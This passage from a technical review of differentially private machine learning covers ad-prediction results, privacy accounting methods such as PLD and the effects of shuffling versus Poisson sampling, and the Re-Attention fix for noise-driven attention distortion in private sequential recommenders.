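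The privacy unit was one training example, not one person. The researchers set δ to one over the number of training examples, which is looser than usual. They also left the privacy loss from tuning out of ε.

The click and conversion tasks were evaluated with AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Results for these tasks are reported as the relative increase in 1 − AUC over a model trained without privacy. Conversion counts were evaluated with the Poisson log loss, which measures how badly the predicted average fits the actual count.

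| ε | Clicks | Conversions | Conversion counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.11% | 9.99% | 97.04% |
| 1 | 13.58% | 9.51% | 85.71% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 8.55% | 68.19% |
| 5 | 7.40% | 7.84% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 6.27% | 7.28% | 60.64% |
| 30 | 5.67% | 6.45% | 46.00% |
| 50 | 5.56% | 5.84% | 41.20% |

The non-private click model had an AUC of 0.806. Private training increased the loss by 6.27% at ε = 10, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.794, and by 16.11% at ε = 0.5, which corresponds to 0.774. The model at ε = 0.5 therefore lost about a tenth of the non-private model's advantage over guessing.

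The figures for conversion counts are not comparable with the others, although they look far worse. The study's version of the Poisson loss leaves out a term that depends only on the true counts, and including it would change the percentages but not the predictions. The private models clearly did worse on this task, but 97.04% does not mean that their errors doubled. The researchers kept the non-private losses on the private datasets confidential, so outsiders cannot convert the percentages into a more meaningful measure.

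Relaxing the privacy guarantee also had diminishing returns. On the click task, most of the improvement came between ε = 0.5 and ε = 5, and a loss of 5.56% remained at ε = 50, where the noise is relatively small. Clipping bias probably accounts for part of this loss, and differences in the optimiser and other settings may also contribute. The study did not separate these effects.

**Clipping norm.** With batches of 1,024 and eight epochs, the click model reached these AUCs:

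| ε | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.747 |

Of the three clipping norms (C), the best was 1 at ε = 0.5 and 3 at ε = 8, in line with the usual rule. However, the researchers fixed the learning rate at 0.01, so raising C also lengthened the steps. With σ = 1, the noise alone would move the parameters a distance of about 2.6 per step at C = 30, compared with 0.09 at C = 1. This may be why the results differ from those of Rehn and colleagues, who retuned the learning rate for every setting.

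**Batch size.** The model with C = 30 and ε = 0.5 had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 16,384 and the number of epochs from 8 to 64, with C and ε unchanged, increased the AUC to 0.774. The larger batches required a larger σ, but Räisä and colleagues found that σ rises more slowly than the batch size, so the noise in the averaged gradient still shrank.

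The increase from 0.5 to 0.774 overstates the benefit of large batches, because C = 30 was a bad choice for small batches. The best small-batch result at ε = 0.5 was 0.750, so large batches improved on it by 0.024, using eight times as much computation. They halved the number of steps from roughly 250,000 to 125,000, which was evidently still enough.

For the final click results, the researchers increased the batch size to 65,536 and the number of epochs to 150, and tuned C for each ε. The AUC stayed at 0.774 at ε = 0.5 and rose from 0.781 to 0.789 at ε = 3. The non-private model needed only five epochs. According to the study, each private step can run almost as fast as an ordinary one, but a private model that makes 30 times as many passes over the data still takes far more computation to train.

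The study also tested microbatches, which are small groups of examples whose gradients DP-SGD averages before clipping the result. As in user-wise DP-SGD, the average can be shorter than a single gradient, so it loses less to clipping. But the sum then contains fewer clipped vectors, so the noise grows in proportion to group size. Small groups improved the AUC, and tuning group size together with C improved it further. As groups grew larger, the AUC eventually fell, and it began to fall at smaller group sizes when ε was small.

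### Settings carried over from ordinary training

The best non-private click model used batches of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.01 and Yogi, an adaptive optimiser that sets each parameter's step size based on the size of its past gradients. Denison and colleagues first applied DP-SGD's clipping and noise without changing these settings, and the AUC was clearly lower than with retuned settings. They then compared five optimisers at three learning rates each and chose plain SGD for the rest of the study.

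Such settings fail because they suit gradients without added noise. In ordinary training, small batches take little compute, and the random variation between them can help a model generalise. Under DP-SGD with σ = 1 and a batch of 1,024, the noise added to the 78-million-parameter model's gradient has a norm more than eight times that of the largest possible signal. A learning rate that works well with clean gradients will also move the model's weights in response to this noise. Adaptive optimisers have a further problem because they estimate the size of past gradients from values that may be mostly noise.

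A common way to choose the clipping norm C is to train without noise, find the smallest C that only slightly reduces accuracy, and reuse it for private training. Rehn and colleagues argue that this works only if the noise leaves the gradients' lengths roughly unchanged.

### Later work on ad models

Several later studies go beyond the 2023 results, which may no longer be the best achievable. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024) considers ads for which an attacker already knows some features, such as the website that shows the ad. Its hybrid method first trains on the known features with randomly altered labels, then uses the rest of the privacy budget for DP-SGD on all features. This method beat DP-SGD alone over a wide range of ε on two Criteo datasets and one non-public dataset.

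The comparison includes a user-level test with a cap on each person's examples. But the hybrid guarantee does not protect the features the attacker is assumed to know. The researchers also had to choose the sensitive columns arbitrarily, because Criteo does not disclose what they mean.

*Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (2023) presents two algorithms that avoid adding noise to the entire embedding table, with little loss of accuracy. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025) introduces a larger public dataset designed around the limits that browsers plan to place on advertising data.

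The stated ε values may also need correction. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scalable DP-SGD* that they knew of no earlier training run on a massive dataset that sampled its batches the way the standard privacy calculation assumes.

### Plain and adaptive optimisers

In Google's tests, plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 did better than with 0.01 at large ε and worse at small ε. A theory by Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues predicts this shift. They approximated the training steps by a continuous random process to calculate how fast the error falls and where it settles. They compared DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount. Few people use DP-SignSGD in practice, but it is a stand-in for Adam, the most popular adaptive optimiser, which is harder to analyse.

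| | DP-SGD | DP-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings at every ε: error from privacy noise | proportional to 1/ε² | proportional to 1/ε |
| Same settings at every ε: speed of learning | does not depend on ε | proportional to ε |
| Retuned for each ε: best learning rate | proportional to ε | does not depend on ε |
| Retuned for each ε: limit on the remaining error | proportional to 1/ε | proportional to 1/ε |

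When ε is small, halving it without changing the other settings quadruples the error from privacy noise with DP-SGD but only doubles it with DP-SignSGD.

Halving ε doubles σ, which doubles the length of every random movement in DP-SGD. The error depends on the square of that length, so it quadruples. In DP-SignSGD, the movements stay the same length, but the signs become less reliable. When noise dominates, the probability that a sign is correct exceeds one half by an amount roughly proportional to ε. The rate of progress therefore falls in proportion to ε, and the error settles at a level proportional to 1/ε.

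With fixed settings, whether DP-SGD or DP-SignSGD is more accurate depends on batch size as well as ε. If the gradients of individual examples vary a great deal relative to the batch size, DP-SignSGD has the lower error at every ε. Otherwise, DP-SignSGD has the lower error only below a threshold value of ε, and larger batches lower that threshold. In tests on film reviews with batches of 48 to 80, the threshold moved as predicted.

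Retuning the learning rate removes most of the difference between the two methods. DP-SGD reaches comparable errors if the developer lowers its learning rate as ε decreases. In the experiments, DP-SGD at first fell far behind at small ε because the researchers' search for the best learning rate had not included low enough values. It caught up once they added lower ones. The same oversight may explain some earlier reports that plain SGD performs poorly under strict privacy.

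Adaptive optimisers are therefore the safer choice when retuning is impractical, especially since each trial on private data uses some of the privacy budget. The theory gives no reason to prefer them if the developer can tune carefully. This fits Google's results, in which plain SGD worked well after a search over learning rates.

One model in the experiments classified 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative, another tagged 246,092 sentences from Stack Overflow, and a third predicted ratings in MovieLens-100k, which contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. In all three, DP-Adam followed the same pattern as DP-SignSGD. The MovieLens model is the closest to a recommender, but it does not use the order of the ratings, and its privacy unit is a single rating.

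On the film reviews, the paper reports privacy budgets of ε = 5.425 at σ = 0.5, 2.712 at σ = 1 and 0.226 at σ = 12, so ε is exactly inversely proportional to σ. A proper privacy calculation gives this pattern only when the noise is large. As σ gets small, the true ε rises much faster. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how the error depends on the amount of noise, but weaker evidence of how it depends on ε.

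The theory assumes a smooth loss function, small steps and at least about 10,000 parameters. It also assumes that the random variation in the gradients is about equally large in every direction. Embedding tables do not meet this last assumption, because rows for popular items receive a signal in most batches and rows for rare items in very few. The MovieLens model contains such tables and still followed the predicted rates, but its dataset includes about 6% of all possible ratings, which makes it far denser than a typical shopping log.

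## How sampling and accounting turn noise into a privacy budget

The privacy guarantee depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of training steps T. With σ = 4.84, ε can be 0.2 or 48, depending on q and T.

### Composition

Suppose an attacker sees the noisy sum of gradients from one training step. The privacy loss of that output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if the batch includes Ana to its probability if the batch does not. A large positive loss is strong evidence that she was in the batch. The loss is random because the noise is random, and an (ε, δ) guarantee roughly means that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

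If Ana is certain to be in the batch and her clipped gradient has the full length C, the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. Losses from successive steps add up, which is called composition. After T such steps, the total has mean T/(2σ²) and standard deviation √T/σ. Chua and colleagues note in *Scalable DP-SGD* that T such releases are exactly as private as a single release with noise multiplier σ/√T.

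Textbooks give a simple formula for the noise that one release needs:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The formula applies when ε is below 1. At the limit of ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 4.84. The formula cannot describe a training run because it contains neither T nor q, but a location study discussed later relies on it. The table shows the privacy guarantee that σ = 4.84 provides in three situations.

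| What the attacker sees | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| One noisy sum that includes Ana | 1 (0.75 by an exact calculation) |
| 1,000 noisy sums that all include Ana | 48 |
| 1,000 noisy sums that each include Ana with probability 1% | about 0.22 |

### Why random sampling helps

The difference between 48 and 0.22 comes from sampling. When q is 1%, about 990 of the 1,000 sums contain nothing from Ana, and the attacker does not know which ones. If one step is (ε, δ)-private for the people in the batch, then for the whole population ε falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ falls to qδ. At ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the new ε is 0.017. Researchers call this privacy amplification by subsampling. It depends on keeping the batches secret, because an attacker who knows which batches included Ana can ignore the rest.

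Adding 0.017 over 1,000 steps would give a total ε of 17, far more than 0.22. Simple addition assumes that every step leaks as much as its guarantee allows. But some outputs make Ana's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so the losses partly cancel. An older result, the strong composition theorem, accounts for this cancellation, and its total grows roughly with √T when the loss per step is small. It uses only each step's ε and δ, not the shape of the noise.

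### The moments accountant and the privacy-loss distribution

Abadi and colleagues used the shape of the noise to obtain a much tighter total. Their moments accountant works in three stages:

1. For each of many values of λ, compute the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × privacy loss) for one step.
2. Add these logarithms over all the steps. Call the total for a given λ α(λ).
3. For a chosen ε, bound δ by exp(α(λ) − λε), using whichever λ gives the smallest bound.

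With q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this method gives ε = 1.26, whereas strong composition gives 9.34. Later software usually expresses the same calculation in terms of Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, so the method is often called a Rényi accountant.

The third stage loses some precision because it bounds the probability of a large loss from a set of averages. An accountant based on the privacy-loss distribution (PLD) instead stores the whole distribution of the loss on a fine grid. It combines the steps by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent random quantities, and can calculate upper and lower limits on the true ε.

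The PLD accountant can give a much lower ε than the Rényi accountant. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) considers one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The Rényi accountant gives ε = 3.43 and the PLD accountant gives 1.96. The training procedure and its actual protection are the same in both cases, but the PLD calculation proves a stronger guarantee.

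The tighter calculation lets a developer add less noise for the same ε. In Denison and colleagues' ad-click experiments, PLD accounting improved accuracy at every ε they compared, with the largest gains at small ε. They presented the comparison only as a graph, so the exact gains are not available. Their models do not process sequences, but the benefit comes entirely from the lower noise, so it does not depend on the type of model.

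Both accountants calculate privacy loss against an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, although many companies release only the last one. Liang, Zhang and colleagues derive guarantees for the final model alone in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*. If training also keeps the parameters within a fixed region, their bound on the privacy loss stops growing after enough steps. The result requires a smooth loss function. In its general form, the bound's increase per step scales with q, while the usual bound's scales with q², so it can be weaker when q is small. Chua and colleagues cite a proof by Annamalai that hiding the intermediate models gives no better guarantee in general for the non-convex losses of neural networks. A developer who wants to claim a stronger guarantee from hiding them has to show that the extra assumptions hold.

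### A worked example

A rough calculation by hand shows how q, T and σ interact. Consider the ratio of probabilities from one step in which Ana would certainly take part. When she is absent, this ratio has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. Sampling shrinks its deviations from 1 by a factor of q. The variances add over T independent steps, so the combined standard deviation is about

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

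With many steps, the total privacy loss is approximately normal, and the whole run is about as private as one noisy release with noise multiplier 1/μ. The exact formula for a single release then gives

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose a shop has 100,000 customers, samples an average of 1,000 per step and trains for 1,000 steps with σ = 1. Each sampled customer contributes one clipped gradient per step, so the guarantee is user-level. The sampling rate is 0.01 and μ = 0.01 × √(1,000 × 1.718) = 0.41. At ε = 1.62, the two terms in the formula are about 10.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. Their difference is δ, so ε is roughly 1.6 at δ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

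With ten times as many customers and the same batch size, q falls to 0.001:

| Customers | Steps | Average uses of each customer | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The noise in each averaged gradient is the same in all three rows because σ and the batch size have not changed. The larger shop has a much smaller ε because each customer is in fewer batches. Even if it trains ten times as long, and so uses each customer's data as often as the smaller shop does, its ε is less than a third of the smaller shop's. This is why a company with millions of users can often provide user-level privacy when a small clinic cannot.

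These figures are approximations and can understate ε. For 256 steps with q = 1/256, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε = 0.27, while *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) reports 0.37 from a PLD accountant. In the example above with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, the formula gives about 0.28 and the PLD accountant gives 1.96. With so little noise, a few rare outputs have very large privacy losses, which a normal distribution misses. The formula is useful for understanding the trade-offs, but a published guarantee should come from a numerical accountant.

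### The shuffling gap

Privacy calculations that account for sampling assume that each person enters each batch independently with probability q. This method, called Poisson sampling, produces batches of varying size. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, which is faster and easier to run on modern hardware. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues described shuffling as the practical method but assumed Poisson sampling in their analysis, and many later developers did the same.

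For one pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua and colleagues found these limits:

| σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, processing the data in a fixed, known order gives ε = 10.997, so shuffling provides almost no amplification there.

Shuffling is weaker because other people's data can reveal which batch contains Ana's. Suppose each person contributes one number, +1 for Ana and −1 for everyone else. With 100 people per batch, every batch without Ana sums to −100. Her batch sums to −98, or to −99 if a blank record replaces her data. Either sum stands out, so the attacker knows which batch to examine. Under Poisson sampling, other people's data is assigned to batches independently of Ana's, so it reveals nothing about where hers went.

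In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to several passes over the data and trained models on about 46 million Criteo ad examples, again without sequences. Shuffling and Poisson sampling gave similar accuracy at the same σ. When both had to meet the same small ε, shuffling needed more noise and was less accurate, even though the calculation used an optimistic estimate of its privacy. Shuffling did slightly better at large ε, because Poisson sampling can need more noise there.

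They also showed how to use Poisson sampling on large datasets. Their software assigns records to batches across many machines, fills small batches with dummy records of zero weight and trims batches that exceed a maximum size. A small addition to δ accounts for the trimming. Poisson sampling leaves about 37% of records unused in what would normally be one pass, and about 0.7% in five. This hurt accuracy in non-private training but made little difference once they added noise.

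A theoretical lower limit on ε does not show how much a real model leaks. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured this leakage by repeatedly training models with and without a chosen record and testing how well an attacker could tell the difference. They trained a small image network with shuffling and a stated ε of 1. With batches of 100, the attack gave a lower limit of 3.46 on the actual ε. With batches of 1,000, the limit was only 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value but does not confirm it. Across their experiments, the measured leakage was up to four times the stated ε. The attackers were strong, and the gaps often appeared only with small batches, but a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold in those cases too.

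Incomplete shuffling can be worse. Some data loaders shuffle only within a limited buffer, so records in a date-ordered click log tend to stay near their original positions. Someone who knows when Ana shopped can then guess which steps used her data. In Annamalai and colleagues' tests, partial shuffling with a stated ε of 0.1 had a measured leakage of 0.29. Forming the batches first and shuffling only their order gave 1.00.

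### Random allocation

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer method that combines the convenience of shuffling with guarantees close to those of Poisson sampling. It assigns each record independently to one randomly chosen batch per pass. Batch sizes vary, so the other records no longer reveal Ana's position. The method is always at least as private as shuffling, and it gave similar accuracy on two Criteo datasets at noise levels used in practice. Random allocation generalizes this method by assigning each record to k random steps out of T.

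Random allocation is harder to account for than Poisson sampling because a record's participation in one step affects its chances in the others. Che and Xu worked out when a developer can reuse the Poisson formulas. They can be used in a Rényi accountant for integer orders of at least 2, with a separate check for the case where the attacker looks for evidence of Ana's absence. They can't be used in a PLD accountant, because Poisson sampling sometimes leaves Ana out of the entire run, while random allocation always uses her. At 256 steps with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the Poisson formula gives a δ of 0.0621, slightly below the true 0.0624.

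The choice of a valid method still makes a large difference. Che and Xu calculated these values of ε for one use per record, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Method | 256 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi accountant with Poisson formulas | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| PLD accountant with a corrected Poisson formula | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Direct calculation for random allocation | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Researchers still have no tight accountant for ordinary shuffling. A developer who has already trained a model that way can report the fixed-order guarantee, which is valid but often much weaker. For a new model, Poisson sampling or random allocation is the better choice.

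### DP-FTRL

DP-FTRL avoids the sampling assumption. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a private version of "follow the regularised leader" (FTRL), a training rule that computes each new model from the sum of all the gradients so far. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of private collaborative learning, DP-FTRL replaces amplification with tree aggregation.

Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and each person takes part in one of them. If every step adds fresh noise, the final total contains 1,000 separate draws. Their combined standard deviation is √1,000 (about 32) times that of one draw.

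Tree aggregation instead adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 consecutive steps. The total after 1,000 steps needs six blocks, because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Ana's gradient can enter ten blocks, one of each size, so each block needs √10 times as much noise to give her the same protection. The noise in the total then has a standard deviation √6 × √10, or about 7.7, times that of one original draw, instead of 32 times.

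Successive totals share blocks, so their noise is correlated, and later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. The privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly which step used Ana's data, so it does not depend on the order in which people take part. This suits systems such as Google's keyboard, where phones are available only at certain times. The developer must still limit how often each person takes part, because each additional contribution affects more blocks.

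When a developer can sample properly, DP-SGD benefits from privacy amplification, and some studies have found it more accurate than DP-FTRL. Chua and colleagues suggest that DP-FTRL might be more accurate in some of these comparisons if the DP-SGD results came from shuffled data and their privacy loss were calculated correctly.

### The privacy cost of tuning

A privacy accountant normally covers one training run, but developers usually try many combinations of learning rate, clipping norm and batch size before the final run. In the example with 100,000 customers, ten runs with the same σ, q and T multiply μ by √10, to 1.31. If the developer publishes all ten results, ε rises from about 1.6 to 6.0.

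If the clipping norm is chosen from trials without noise, one unusual customer could change which norm performs best. The published choice would then reveal something about that customer, and differential privacy would not limit how much. Papernot and Steinke (2022), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy*, demonstrate that settings chosen this way can leak private information. They also analyse a safer procedure that draws the number of trials at random, makes every trial differentially private and releases only the best result. Under certain conditions, the added privacy loss is modest because the other results stay secret.

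Like most researchers, Denison and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from tuning on the private data, so their ε covers only the final training run. A developer can avoid this loss by tuning on public data, but the settings that work best on it may not suit the private data.

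## Why rare items suffer and how noise distorts attention

DP-SGD adds equally strong noise to every row of the embedding table, but the rows of rare items seldom receive a useful signal. This imbalance makes rare items hard to learn and, in a transformer, also distorts attention.

### Effective noise for one item

Take an item that appears in a share p of the training sequences. A batch of B sequences contains about B·p that include it. Only these sequences use the item's row as input, so only they send it a gradient from the input side of the network. The noise on the row's summed gradient has standard deviation σC in every coordinate. Dividing by the number of useful sequences gives

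σC / (B·p).

Ding and colleagues set C = 1 and call the result, σ/(B·p), the effective error. Every sequence uses the transformer's other weights, so their p is 1 and their effective error is σ/B. The table compares two items at B = 1,024 and σ = 1.

| | Popular item, p = 0.3 | Rare item, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful sequences in an average batch | 307 | 1 |
| Effective noise | 0.003 | 0.98 |
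| Batches with no useful sequence | almost none | 36% |

The rare item has 300 times as much effective noise. Relaxing the privacy guarantee lowers σ and so reduces the noise for both items, but the ratio stays at 300 because it depends only on the data. Reducing the rare item's effective noise to 0.003 would require a batch of about 307,000 sequences, roughly 50 times the number of users in MovieLens-1M.

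Ding and colleagues' models store 64 numbers per item, so with σ = 1 the noise on one row's summed gradient has a typical length of √64 · C, or 8C. A single sequence can contribute at most C to the gradient of the entire model, spread across all the rows and weights it uses. One useful sequence therefore cannot outweigh the noise in its step, but three hundred can if their gradients roughly agree.

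Noise also accumulates in the rows of items that rarely appear. Ding and colleagues imagine a dummy item that appears in no sequence. Training adds one random draw to its row at every step, so the row's variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. A popular item's row receives the same noise, but later gradients pull it back towards a useful value. The effective error compares noise with signal in a single step, so it doesn't measure the actual spread of a row's values, which also depends on the learning rate and the optimiser.

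Items in most shopping data are more like the rare item than the popular one. *MLSA4Rec* (2024) lists 6,040 users, 3,416 films and 999,611 ratings for MovieLens-1M, and 14,494 users, 6,950 products and 132,209 reviews for a filtered version of Amazon's video games category. If nobody has the same item twice, the average film appears in 4.8% of sequences and the average game product in 0.13%. A batch of 1,024 would hold about 50 useful sequences for the film and 1.3 for the game product. The typical item has even fewer, because a few bestsellers raise the average.

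### Gradients from the output side

The formula counts only the input side. Many recommenders, including SASRec, use the same embedding table for the history and the candidates (tied embeddings). If such a model also uses a full softmax, which turns the scores of all items into probabilities that sum to 1, every item's row receives a gradient from every prediction.

Let h be the vector that the network computes from a history, and let P be the probability that the softmax gives to an item. The gradient for that item's row, from its use in scoring, is

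- (P − 1)·h if the item is the true next one, which pulls the row towards h;
- P·h if it is not, which pushes the row away from h.

With 3,416 films, an untrained model gives each film a probability of about 0.0003, so one prediction only slightly pushes down the score of a film the user did not choose next. These pushes help the model learn that a film is rare, but they provide little information about which other films it resembles. The stronger and more informative upward pull occurs only when someone chooses the film next, which seldom happens for a rare film.

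Rare items therefore get more signal than σ/(B·p) implies, though much of that signal reflects their popularity. Other training methods give them less signal. SASRec's original method compares each true next item with one randomly drawn alternative, as *gSASRec* (2023) explains, so most rows receive no output-side gradient from a given prediction.

### Attention distraction

A transformer can make matters worse, because its attention mechanism responds to uncertainty in an uneven way. To decide how much weight item i in a history should get, the network computes a query vector q for the current position and a key vector Kᵢ for the item. The weight is

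exp(q·Kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·Kⱼ),

where the sum runs over the items in the history. The key comes from the item's embedding, so a noisy row produces a noisy key.

The exponential turns symmetric noise into an upward bias. Suppose an item's score q·Kᵢ should be 0, and noise makes it +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average score is still 0, but the exponentials are 2.72 and 0.37, and their average is 1.54 instead of 1. If the key has Gaussian noise with variance sᵢ² in each coordinate, the average exponential rises by the factor

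exp(‖q‖² sᵢ² / 2),

where ‖q‖ is the length of the query. Ding and colleagues call the result attention distraction. Items with noisier keys attract more attention on average, regardless of their relevance.

The bias grows quickly with the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in a score inflates the exponential by 0.5%, a standard deviation of 1 inflates it by 65%, and a standard deviation of 2 multiplies it by 7.4. Stricter privacy raises the noise for every item, but the inflation falls mainly on rare ones. The distortion depends on how skewed the data are as well as on σ, because the factors would largely cancel in the division if all keys were equally noisy.

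Suppose Ana's history includes an obscure tent peg that has no bearing on her next purchase and would receive 1% of the attention without noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its score raises that share to 1.6% on average. This increase is harmless for one item, but a history full of obscure products can take a substantial share of attention from the few that matter.

### The Re-Attention correction

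Ding and colleagues' remedy, the Re-Attention Mechanism, estimates each item's inflation factor and divides it out:

1. Assign every item's embedding an uncertainty of σ/(B·p), and all other weights an uncertainty of σ/B.
2. Calculate how this uncertainty passes through each layer until it reaches the keys.
3. Divide each attention weight by the estimated factor exp(‖q‖² sᵢ² / 2).

The second step borrows from Bayesian deep learning, a field that tracks uncertainty through neural networks. When an uncertain input x meets an uncertain weight w, the variance of their product is

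var(x)·var(w) + var(x)·mean(w)² + var(w)·mean(x)².

A similar formula covers the network's non-linear functions. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the formula gave an output variance of 0.3408 for a standard normal input, compared with 0.3418 in a simulation with a million samples. The method doesn't need such simulations during training, so it adds little computation.

The correction leaves DP-SGD's privacy guarantee intact. It changes how the model processes a sequence, but it does not make one person's gradient depend on another person's data, and clipping still limits each person's influence.

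It requires the item frequencies p, which come from private data. Ding and colleagues assume that a differentially private count is already available, or that the developer knows the frequencies from elsewhere. They describe private counting as easy, but their stated ε does not include the privacy budget that counting uses. This omission may matter under user-level privacy, since a person who has rated 165 films changes 165 counts.

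Several approximations also limit the method. It treats the keys as Gaussian and uses the noisy parameters as estimates of their own noise-free values. It also computes item frequencies only from appearances in the input, although the model it corrects has tied embeddings, which also receive gradients from the output side. Leaving out the output side probably overstates the uncertainty of rare items.

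The formula also assumes that the item deserves little attention. In the tent-peg example, dividing 1.6% by 1.65 gives 0.97%, very close to the correct 1%. But if an item deserves 12% and its score has a standard deviation of 2, its average attention rises only to 22%, because attention weights cannot exceed 1. The correction still divides by 7.4, which leaves 3%. Under heavy noise, the method can therefore suppress a relevant rare item.

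The correction removes the average bias over many possible draws of the noise, but a trained model contains only one draw. A given rare item's score is as likely to be too low as too high, and the method reduces its weight in both cases. In practice, it gives less weight to items whose scores are uncertain. *DPFormer* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, derives the same factor and reports the same accuracy figures.

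### The MovieLens and Amazon benchmark

Ding and colleagues tested the correction on MovieLens-1M and the far sparser Amazon games category. They removed users and items with fewer than five actions and held out each user's last item for testing. Each user supplied exactly one training sequence, so the privacy guarantee is user-level.

The small transformer had two layers and one attention head, and represented each item with 64 numbers. The comparison also included a GRU and an LSTM. Each model used the same embeddings for input and output unless the table states otherwise. The researchers trained for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser and scaled every gradient to length 1 instead of shortening only the long ones. They tried batch sizes from 256 to 4,096 and five learning rates. They ranked the true next item against the whole catalogue and ran each experiment five times.

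The tables give HIT@10 and then NDCG@10, both in per cent. On MovieLens-1M:

| Model | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 4.58 / 2.26 | 4.75 / 2.40 | 5.53 / 2.81 |
| LSTM | 5.08 / 2.65 | 5.41 / 2.76 | 5.55 / 2.95 |
| Transformer, separate embeddings | 4.47 / 2.33 | 5.11 / 2.56 | 5.39 / 2.74 |
| Transformer | 8.69 / 4.57 | 13.17 / 7.05 | 14.82 / 7.99 |
| Transformer with Re-Attention | 11.13 / 5.88 | 14.31 / 7.70 | 15.40 / 8.42 |

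On Amazon Games:

| Model | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2.46 / 1.13 | 2.22 / 1.33 | 2.48 / 1.47 |
| LSTM | 2.46 / 1.19 | 2.46 / 1.23 | 2.51 / 1.34 |
| Transformer, separate embeddings | 2.36 / 1.16 | 2.38 / 1.20 | 2.47 / 1.40 |
| Transformer | 2.47 / 1.37 | 2.77 / 1.54 | 2.83 / 1.57 |
| Transformer with Re-Attention | 3.01 / 1.64 | 3.70 / 1.98 | 3.73 / 1.99 |

Re-Attention had the best score in every column. On MovieLens, it raised HIT@10 by 28% at ε = 5, 8.7% at ε = 8 and 3.9% at ε = 10, which fits the theory that distraction worsens with noise. The gain at ε = 5 is several times the variation between runs, but the gain at ε = 10 is not much larger than it. Training was also steadier with Re-Attention, whereas the plain transformer's accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch, especially on Amazon.

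The Amazon results fit the theory less well. The gains in HIT@10 were 22%, 34% and 31%, so the correction helped least where the noise was strongest. Ding and colleagues suspect that sparse data and overwhelming noise limited what any model could learn at ε = 5. The GRU, the LSTM and the transformer with separate embeddings all scored between 2.2% and 2.5% at every ε. They may have learned little more than which products are popular. A baseline that recommends the bestsellers to everyone would test this, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

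The experiment does not show why the correction works. Ding and colleagues plotted attention weights for five sequences and found that some items received more attention at ε = 5 than at ε = 10, as the theory predicts. They did not compare their formula with a simpler rule that reduces attention to rare items by a fixed amount. They also did not report accuracy separately for popular and rare items, so the higher averages could come entirely from better predictions of popular ones.

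The absolute scores may be slightly optimistic because the paper describes a test item for each user but no separate item for tuning. The ε also does not cover the privacy loss from searching over settings. The paper sets δ to one over the size of the dataset, which is looser than usually advised. This is about 0.00017 if the size means MovieLens's 6,040 users.

### How much accuracy privacy cost

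The benchmark has no non-private model, so it shows which private model is best but not how much accuracy is lost to privacy. A non-private baseline has to come from another study that ranks the whole catalogue. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) compared four models on five datasets, including MovieLens-1M and Amazon Games. On every dataset, ranking the true item against a random sample instead of the whole catalogue could change the order of the models.

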